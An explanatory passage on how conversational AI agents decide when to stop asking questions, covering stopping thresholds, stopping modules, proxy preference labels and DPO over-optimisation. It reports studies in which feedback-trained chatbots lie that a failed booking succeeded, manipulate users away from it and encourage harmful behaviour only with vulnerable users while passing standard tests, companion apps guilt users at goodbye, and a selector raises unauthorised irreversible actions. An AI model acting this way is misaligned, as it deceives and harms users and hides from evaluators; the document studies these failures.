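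A poor first question was often recoverable. For 12 of 14 models, runs that missed with the first question but hit with the second reached sufficiency at a rate within 5 percentage points of the rate for runs that hit with the first. This comparison includes only runs that recovered immediately, so it doesn't show how often models recover. Across models, the correlation between final sufficiency and the number of turns rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing. Better models may simply ask for longer and choose better questions.

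Developers can test an agent by refusing to accept an answer until it has made a minimum number of queries. Suppose the pharmacy assistant recommends a medicine after asking only about fever. With a minimum of three questions, it might go on to ask for the man's temperature and whether he has a cough. If so, it was able to ask the right questions but stopped too early. If it asks about his job and his sleep instead, more turns won't help, and it needs better training on which questions to ask. Levy and colleagues' model trained on stop contrasts alone had this second problem, since it kept asking without finding more evidence.

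A minimum number of questions is more useful for diagnosing the fault than for correcting it in a deployed agent. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the opening facts narrow the animal to a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Identifying it may take three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers. But if the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough to identify it, and a minimum of three would make the agent ask two unnecessary questions.

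### Tuning a threshold for each decision time

An agent that asks good questions but ends conversations too early or too late may need only a different stopping threshold. The sales-call agent of Manzoor and colleagues can be adjusted this way. Its model, fine-tuned on the best quitting time for each past call, gives a probability of quitting at 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The agent ends the call if the probability reaches the threshold for that time.

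Manzoor and colleagues choose the thresholds on 3,499 validation calls, which they didn't use for fine-tuning. For call $i$ at time $t$, let $p_t^i$ be the probability of quitting, $R_t^i$ the total reward if the call ends now, and $R_{>t}^i$ the total reward if it continues and the later thresholds decide. Over $N$ calls, the threshold is

$$\lambda_t=\arg\max_{\lambda}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{cases}R_t^i & \text{if } p_t^i\ge\lambda,\\ R_{>t}^i & \text{if } p_t^i<\lambda.\end{cases}$$

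Suppose the validation set has two calls. Call A has a quit probability of 0.7 and a reward of −1 if ended now or −4 if continued. Call B has a quit probability of 0.4 and a reward of −1 if ended now or +6 if continued.

| Threshold | Call A | Call B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or lower | ends, −1 | ends, −1 | −1 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.7 | ends, −1 | continues, +6 | 2.5 |
| Above 0.7 | continues, −4 | continues, +6 | 1 |

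The best threshold lies between the two probabilities. Always quitting gives −1 and never quitting gives 1.

Tuning starts with the last decision and works backwards. If the calls above are at 90 seconds, the agent sets the 90-second threshold first, then the 60-second one. Continuing with call A at 60 seconds now leads to −1 instead of −4, because the 90-second threshold will end the call, so there is less to gain from ending it early. Working backwards also takes less computation. With 100 candidate values per threshold and three decision times, testing every combination would take a million evaluations, while tuning one threshold at a time takes 300.

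As Manzoor and colleagues describe the procedure, the average at each time covers every validation call, including those an earlier threshold would already have ended. The threshold at 90 seconds may therefore not be the best one for the calls that reach that point.

The thresholds also account for the value of time. Manzoor and colleagues value a minute by the sales expected from spending it on new calls. With a 5.5% success rate and an average call of 195 seconds, one sale is worth about 59 minutes. The longest successful call took less than 52 minutes, so it was always best to stay on a call that would end in a sale. The training labels therefore depend only on whether the call eventually failed, and the value of time affects the agent's behaviour only through the thresholds. If time became somewhat more valuable, the firm could retune the thresholds using the probabilities it already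 had.

This may also explain why the agent did better than ordinary classifiers. Manzoor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict failure at each of the three times, then tested the classifiers alone and in sequence. All of these policies beat the salespeople, but none matched the agent. The classifiers' thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which ignores the value of a sale and the cost of a minute. The agent also learned from all three times together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

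### What a threshold cannot correct

In the later campaign, Manzoor and colleagues used the same model and thresholds with customers of a cheaper brand. The agent lost 19% of sales (77 of 405) when it could not quit at 30 seconds and 32% (130) when it could, compared with 3% and 17% in the original campaign. The expected gains in the later campaign come entirely from using the saved time to make new calls, so a firm with no customers left to call would only have lost sales.

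The second campaign shows why the test should include whole task types held out of training. The agent looked much safer on the first test set, which came from the same month and campaign as the training calls. Tuning the thresholds on some calls from the new campaign might have prevented some of the lost sales, but Manzoor and colleagues didn't try it.

A threshold also can't make up for a model that ranks calls poorly. When Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters replaced GPT-4.1, the agent kept only 115 of the original campaign's 132 sales, or 86 with the 30-second option. Its expected gains were 9% and 16%, less than half the gains with GPT-4.1. These figures all come from replaying recorded calls, and the salespeople never worked with the agent. Every recorded call lasted at least a minute, so the data can't show how well salespeople judge when to quit before then.

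The same adjustment should work for an agent that asks its own questions. Developers would disable the stop action on the development tasks and let the agent ask questions up to the limit. At each turn, they would record its probability of stopping and how good its answer would have been if it had stopped. They could then test any threshold on these records, because the threshold doesn't affect which questions the agent asks. After DPO with a low $\beta$, many stopping probabilities may be close to 0 or 1, so it makes sense to search over log-odds instead of evenly spaced probabilities.

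Lowering the threshold makes the agent stop more often in both finished and unfinished states. For an agent like Levy and colleagues' final questioner, this can raise the stop-when-done rate, but it also lowers the ask-when-not-done rate. The size of that drop depends on how well the agent's probabilities distinguish finished from unfinished states. If a finished and an unfinished conversation receive the same probability, no threshold can separate them.

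### Giving the decision to a separate module

The sales agent only listens, so it is already a separate stopping module, as is the policy in CaRT. Developers can therefore retrain the stopping decision without changing the questions. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a research interview platform of the same name that divides the work similarly. One model writes follow-up questions. After each question, a classifier reads the transcript of the current topic and decides whether the interviewer has asked enough. If so, the interview moves to the next main question. Another classifier checks whether the respondent has refused to answer.

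A pilot study with 40 participants compared interviews led by an AI with interviews led by trained people. It found no significant difference in how relevant or specific the answers were. The study compared whole interviews, so it doesn't show whether the classifier chose good moments to move on.

A separate module can also control more than the stopping decision. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a selector that chooses the type of action a tool-using agent takes next: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. To get training data, they copied the state of a simulated task at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted action for one turn, and then let the agent finish on its own. They scored each of the 3,115 results, rewarding success and penalising interaction and unauthorised irreversible actions.

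The selector learned to predict these results and rank the actions in each state. When it controlled nearly every turn, the agent's overall benchmark score fell by 0.071. The score rose by 0.034 when the selector stopped intervening and returned control to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. This rule does not itself end the conversation. With the rule in place, the selector overrode the agent at about 23% of decisions.

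The training data may explain the difference. Each result shows what happens when the selector intervenes once and the agent then continues alone. If the selector intervenes at every turn, its predictions no longer match what follows. This is less of a problem for a stopping module, because the agent does nothing after a stop. But the value of continuing still depends on the questions that come next, so the module needs new labels, or at least new thresholds, when the questioner changes.

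On 89 types of task that the selector had not seen, the average gain was between 0.022 and 0.058, depending on the size of the agent. For two of the three sizes, the interval that allows for differences between task types included zero. Liu and colleagues also couldn't establish that the learned choices did better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often. Like the fixed-length baseline, this comparison tests whether the module responds to the state. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every evaluation where Liu and colleagues report their frequency, so a higher overall score didn't mean that the agent was safer.

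### Agents that judge further search useless and continue

A stopping module would be unnecessary if an agent acted on its own judgment of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using questions that require two facts from a small set of paragraphs. In some runs, every search returned an unrelated paragraph. After each search, the researchers made a separate copy of the conversation and asked there for a one-word verdict on the result, useful or useless, so that the request couldn't influence the agent in the original run.

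The agents whose verdicts the researchers recorded called the irrelevant results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. Five of the seven agents in the main comparison each answered at most 7% of questions after judging five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 such questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

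Explaining the situation to the agents did little to fix this. When told it could answer from memory, one model stopped early regardless of what it had found. When the prompt told the models to stop after five useless results, only two of the four open models followed the rule, and only partly. Three smaller models were also shown a running count of their useless results, but still didn't use it to decide when to stop.

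An enforced rule worked better. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Average success across patterns of search failure rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. A limit of five suits the experiment because a failing search recovered after at most three bad results or not at all. If recovery takes longer, the rule can make the agent give up just before the search recovers.

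Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found similar persistence in coding agents. They gave eight models repair tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only file system. In 98.6% of runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to establish that it needed outside help, usually within about eight steps. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs reached the 80-step limit.

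When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions to use it, only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. Ten runs gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. One small model rarely used the tool, but in a separate test, automatic reminders about the evidence raised its handoff rate from 16.3% to 42.5%.

The two experiments measure different gaps. Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' own judgments, so they can show that agents recognised useless results but continued. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to mark when the evidence was sufficient, so an agent may have seen that evidence without drawing the conclusion.

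Neither result transfers directly to an agent that questions people. The agents in those results should have stopped because their search or repair had failed, whereas the pharmacy assistant usually stops because it has learned enough. An agent learns almost nothing from an irrelevant paragraph, but a patient's "no" to a question about fever can rule out an illness. Patients also get tired of questions, so waiting for five useless answers would be far too slow. The closest parallel to a failed search or repair is a caller who keeps answering "I don't know".

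The method is easier to apply to other agents than the numbers are. After every reply, developers can ask a copy of the agent whether it has enough information to act, then compare its answer with what the agent does and with the required evidence. If the copy correctly answers yes but the agent keeps asking questions, a threshold or an enforced stop may be enough. But Huang and colleagues found that models underestimate how much information they lack, so enforcing a stop at every yes would end some conversations too early.

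## What the preference labels measure, and what they miss

Preference training, like tuning a threshold or adding a stopping module, moves an agent towards whatever its developers measure. The man with a cold wants to get better without answering more questions than he has to, but no training program can observe whether that happens. Trainers instead label pairs by a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the outcome people want. The proxy may be the evidence the agent collects, how closely the agent resembles an expert, somebody's approval of a reply, or the user's engagement or purchases. When the proxy ranks the worse of two outputs higher, DPO trains the agent to favour that output, and adding more pairs labelled the same way won't correct it.

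### A question that costs more than it adds

Suppose the pharmacy assistant has an 80% chance of giving the man the right advice if it stops now, and an 82% chance if it asks one more question. If right advice is worth 1 to him, having to answer the question takes away 0.05.

| Basis of the label | Stop now | Ask first | Preferred output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected | no new fact | one new fact | ask |
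| Chance of right advice | 0.80 | 0.82 | ask |
| Net benefit to the user | 0.80 | 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77 | stop |

Checking whether the advice was right doesn't correct the label, because the probability of right advice also leaves out the trouble the man takes to answer. The assistant should ask only if that trouble counts for less than 0.02.

A question that adds 2 points produces the same label as one that adds 40. If every label in such states favours asking, DPO can make the agent very reluctant to stop, even if the questions barely helped.

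The net benefit also depends on how serious the mistakes are. Suppose the 2 points are all cases in which the man urgently needs a doctor, and missing one is five times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The question is then worth 0.10, and the assistant should ask it. A label that subtracts a penalty for asking a question but treats all wrong advice alike would favour stopping here, which could be dangerous.

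### How each label shifts stopping and questions

| Label | Effect on stopping | Effect on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected | later, unless questions carry a cost | more that find listed facts quickly |
| Resemblance to an expert | near the expert's usual stopping point | more that experts ask, including routine ones |
| Approval of a single reply | earlier, if raters prefer answers to questions | more that are pleasant to read |
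| Engagement | later | more that keep the user talking |
| Sales | earlier or later, depending on what sells | more that lead to a purchase |

Asking another question can't reduce the evidence an agent has collected, so a label based only on evidence never favours stopping while a listed fact is missing, even if that fact is hardly worth another question. The list can also be wrong. For one benchmark, Levy and colleagues used a program that marked a fact as optional when it couldn't find the matching paragraph. Two language models checked a sample of these optional facts and judged 96% of them necessary. Facts marked as optional made up only 3.3% of the facts in that benchmark, but an agent that stopped without them would still appear to have everything it needed.

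Rating replies one at a time probably favours stopping early, since Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected that people who see only the next turn prefer a complete answer over a question. It may also discourage unwelcome questions. The answer to "How much do you drink?" can matter for the choice of medicine, but a user may rate the question lower than a sympathetic remark. Lai and colleagues had to train their clinician model specifically to stop agreeing with children's mistakes, and a rater who likes agreement would push a model towards agreeing with them.

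The effect of using sales as the preference label depends on the setting. On a telecommunications firm's calls, this label favoured ending unpromising calls sooner, which probably suited the customers too. In a pharmacy, it could discourage the assistant from asking a customer about high blood pressure, because the answer might rule out selling a decongestant. It would also count advice to see a doctor as a failure if the customer bought nothing.

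### More evidence, but no clear gain in answers

Levy and colleagues tested a proxy unusually directly by measuring both the evidence their agent found and the answers written from it. The same separate model wrote the final answers for every agent. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model when each agent chose when to stop. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

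| Measure | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence found | +9.6 | −1.2* | +1.5* |
| Answer score | +2.4* | −0.3* | +3.1* |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

The trained agent asked better questions but also stopped sooner, so by the time an answer was written, a clear gain in evidence remained only on MuSiQue. It is therefore not surprising that answers did not clearly improve on the other two benchmarks.

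On MuSiQue, the agent found the fact the answer depended on 9.7 points more often. Levy and colleagues estimated that this should raise the answer score by about 4.3 points, based on how often the untrained model answered well with and without that fact. Their 200 tasks were only enough to reliably detect a gain of 4.7 points or more, slightly above the gain they expected. When they generated the answers again from identical inputs, the gain was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.9, so random variation in the answers was enough to change whether the interval included zero.

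These results don't establish that answers improved, but they also give little reason to think that they didn't. They do suggest that answers improve less than evidence does, since even the expected gain in answers was less than half the gain in crucial evidence. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, showed no clear difference in any of twelve comparisons when told to answer only from the retrieved paragraphs, which left the question open.

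StrategyQA shows a different weakness in the proxy. Coverage counts every required fact equally, so an agent can collect most of them and still miss one that decides the answer. Among runs that ended without the deciding fact, the two versions of the trained agent had chosen to stop in 92% and 86% of them, compared with 39% for the untrained model.

Levy and colleagues also asked two people to compare questions from 100 of their MuSiQue pairs, with the option of declining to choose. One rater made a choice on 63 pairs and agreed with the label on 65% of them. The other made a choice on 68 pairs and agreed with the label on 68%. Guessing would give 50%. On the 56 pairs where both made a choice, they agreed with each other 68% of the time. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.24.

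The label therefore matched each person about as well as the two people matched each other. Disagreement with one rater is weak evidence that the label is wrong, though this level of agreement doesn't show that it is right. The raters agreed much more often (88%, κ = 0.76) on whether a question asked for information that the task had never mentioned. They could recognise what a question asked for even when they disagreed on whether it was the best next step.

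A larger check with language models as raters helps identify the doubtful labels. The models agreed with the label no more often than chance in pairs where the preferred question itself found no required evidence. Such a pair resembles the earlier comparison between asking the man about his job and asking about his sleep, where chance later in the conversation decided which question was preferred. Removing these pairs might make the labels more reliable, but Levy and colleagues didn't test this.

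None of these checks measures the burden on a user. The questions were search queries, and Levy and colleagues count a query as better if it recovers more of the required evidence, whether or not people prefer it. They acknowledge that their scoring can't show whether an agent seeks information without pestering the user, because it doesn't measure how many of the questions put to the user were useful.

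### Purchases at the pharmacy

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for the public version of their pharmacy assistant, using a dataset more than 100 times larger than the one in their experiments and covering ten times as many conditions. They tested it with real customers for four weeks, sending a significant share of users to the new model and a control group to the previous one. In automated and human checks, the new model scored 93% for the completeness of the information it gathered and 88% for good questions. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as conversations with a human service had in historical data.

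Wei and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that their internal scores are good proxies for success. The test is valuable because it shows that the agent works outside recorded dialogues, but it can't show that the scores are good proxies. They report the new model's scores but not the control group's, so we don't know how much, if at all, it improved on the previous model. To show that the scores predict success, they would also need to compare several agents and find that those with higher scores led to better outcomes.

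The purchase figure does not come from a randomised comparison. Customers who used the human service may have had more complicated problems, and prices or demand may have changed since. More importantly, purchases do not measure medical outcomes. The figure counts a man as a success if he buys a decongestant that raises his blood pressure, and as a failure if he rightly goes to a doctor instead. A better test would assign users to the two models at random and record whether they recovered, had side effects or needed a doctor.

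The training reward can also encourage the generic questions that Wei and colleagues warn about, such as the one about pregnancy. Suppose pharmacists went on to learn about pregnancy in 60% of the unfinished conversations. Under the reward values from the paper's offline experiments, an agent that always asked about it would earn 4 in those conversations and 2 in the others, for an average of 3.2. A relevant but imprecise question earns 3, so the agent would do better by ignoring the conversation and always asking about pregnancy, even when the patient was the 35-year-old man.

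Wei and colleagues keep generic facts off the list of missing information. This removes the incentive to ask about them needlessly, but it could also remove the reward for asking about pregnancy when the answer affects which medicine is safe. A more precise rule would list a generic fact only when it could change the advice for that customer.

The list also comes from what pharmacists asked later, so the reward encourages the agent to be as brief as they were. If they skipped a question about allergies, the agent gets no credit for asking it and may lose credit for not stopping. In the public service, experts review conversations that went badly and add them to the examples used to adjust the grading. This can correct omissions that somebody notices, but an allergic reaction at home may never appear in the transcript.

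### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

An imperfect proxy can still be useful for part of the training. Suppose each question raises the man's chance of getting the right advice but reduces the conversation's value to him by 0.05.

| Questions asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of right advice | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Net benefit | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

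If the agent initially ends the conversation immediately, training it to collect more evidence helps until it asks two questions. Further training makes it collect more evidence but leaves the man worse off, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation using one reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the first model's labels, then optimised outputs against the second while tracking the first's score. Optimising the second model's score too far can lower the first's. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it was not obvious that the same would happen.

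In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference, their win rate rose and then fell. Models with a weak penalty reached their highest win rate after training on only a quarter of the data.

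They describe the pattern with a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the quality of the outputs, $d$ measures the distance from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Quality rises until $\log d=a/b-1$ and then falls. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for this exact formula.

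The preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs and two labels, in which the first output is preferred to the second in one label and the second to the first in the other. Suppose the first two outputs are questions about fever and cough, and the third is stopping. If the reference model asks the two questions equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also asks them equally often. An agent that asks each question half the time and one that asks each 1% of the time and stops the other 98% both reach the lowest possible loss, and the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

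The smallest model also relied most on length, a simple feature of the preferred summaries. An agent trained on stop contrasts, especially a small one, might similarly rely on the number of turns. But correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation in the summary experiments, so removing one false cue isn't enough.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reweighting the training examples, the usual way to allow for a difference between the policy that produced the data and the one in training. Over-optimisation may also affect training designed to make models less agreeable. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to write responses that several simulated people with a stake in a situation would accept. The aim was for the model to endorse users'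 actions about as often as a reasonable person would, but its endorsement rate fell in each of three epochs, and the researchers suspect over-optimisation. A model that starts out too agreeable can become too critical, just as an agent that ends conversations too late can learn to end them too soon.

### Training on users' reactions

Users can reward only what they see, although their feedback seems closer to their interests than a list of facts does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

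In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot lied that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more information. The last response matters most for an agent that decides when to stop. The chatbot didn't need the information it asked for, and asking only delayed the bad news, but a proxy that counts questions or user turns could score the extra question as diligence.

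Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying, but the incentive remained, so it learned the less obvious tactic of steering users away from booking.

The harm could also be limited to certain users. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. An average stopping rate could hide a similar problem, such as an agent that keeps lonely users talking but lets others go.

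These experiments used KTO and simulated users, mostly in conversations of one or two turns, so they don't show how often DPO would have the same effect with real people. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to occur with any effective training method, because it comes from the feedback. A different method gave similar results in their preliminary experiments.

Real products can also make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. Five popular apps answered more than a third of farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. A sixth app used none. In experiments with adults in the United States, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

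This shows that resisting a goodbye can raise engagement, so an engagement label could teach an agent to do it. But these apps may not have learned the behaviour that way. Their developers might have written it into the chatbots' instructions, or the models might have picked it up from fictional dialogue. Finding out would require access to the apps' training data and instructions.

### Why trainers use proxies anyway

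The outcome people want is often known too late to use as a label. A pharmacy may never learn whether a customer with a cold recovered, and if he did, he probably would have recovered without the medicine. Facts collected during the conversation are available immediately, and a program can count them.

Outcomes are too coarse to compare most questions, so Levy and colleagues ranked most of their pairs by evidence. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Ranking by evidence gives credit for a useful question even when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

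Training on a proxy can also improve an outcome. The questioner was trained on question-answering tasks, with labels based on lists of evidence, but it also completed more retail customer-service tasks than the untrained model. The customers were simulated, but success didn't depend on the evidence lists. This supports the proxy better than the rise in coverage does, because Levy and colleagues measured coverage with the same lists that produced their labels.

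Preferring the option that gathers more evidence is best justified when the agent is choosing between two questions. Both take the user about the same effort to answer, so the one that yields more evidence is usually better. When the agent is choosing between asking a question and stopping, only the question takes effort, so leaving effort out of the comparison always favours asking.

### Testing the remedies

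Outcome checks can show whether a proxy is worth optimising if they are large enough. If the detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as it usually does, Levy and colleagues would have needed about 240 MuSiQue tasks to detect the expected gain of 4.3 points, and nearly 770 to detect the observed gain of 2.4 points. Running that many tasks is feasible for a benchmark, but a large enough check is much harder for medical outcomes because serious mistakes are rare.

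Recorded outcomes need checking too. Levy and colleagues excluded twenty customer-service runs because the benchmark's reference score disagreed with the recorded outcome. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes a filter for the same benchmark that drops a preference pair if the preferred run had already gone wrong before the two runs separated, or if the rejected action was correct. In the airline tasks, the trained agent's average reward rose from 0.667 to 0.713, but the share of runs in which every action matched the annotations stayed at 46%, so action matching alone would not have shown the improvement.

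An explicit penalty for each question corrects the first example, but somebody has to choose its size. Manzoor and colleagues could value a salesperson's minute by the sales it might produce elsewhere, but that is the cost to the firm, and no similar calculation gives the burden on a patient. Trainers could estimate that burden from how often users give up after another question, though some people leave because they already have what they need. They could also label the pairs under several plausible penalties and see which labels change. In the example, asking is preferred at a penalty of 0.01 and stopping at 0.05, so the pair is a poor one to train on until the right penalty is better known.

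Mixing labels from different proxies is a limited safeguard because DPO doesn't average them. If a small majority of labels favour asking, training with a low $\beta$ can still produce an agent that almost never stops. Trainers can avoid this by combining the benefits and drawbacks of asking into one score before ranking the outputs. They can also keep the proxies separate, using evidence to rank questions and net benefit to decide between asking and stopping.

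Adding good examples from other settings may not help either. Williams and colleagues mixed in general safety data, up to 75% of the training total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It also made the problem harder to see by improving the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Varshney and Yadav had more success mixing different kinds of pairs when each kind targeted a mistake their model actually made.

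Stopping training early can limit over-optimisation, but it requires a reliable sign that quality has begun to fall. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the loss on held-out pairs as only a loose proxy for quality. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking the pairs was strongly related to the quality of its summaries.

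The study of tool-calling agents suggests checking instead whether the preferred outputs remain more probable under the trained model than under the reference model. This was the most informative signal across 16 DPO configurations tested on airline, retail and banking tasks. One configuration improved performance on all three, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent forget how to handle airline and retail tasks. But in the summary experiments, quality at first improved as the preferred outputs became less probable, so this signal may not be reliable for other tasks.

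For an agent that asks questions, it is safer to save several checkpoints, run each on held-out conversations and compare the users' net benefit. But early stopping can only help if training improves the agent before making it worse. If another question would burden the user more than it would help, training on a label that favours asking makes the agent worse from the first update.
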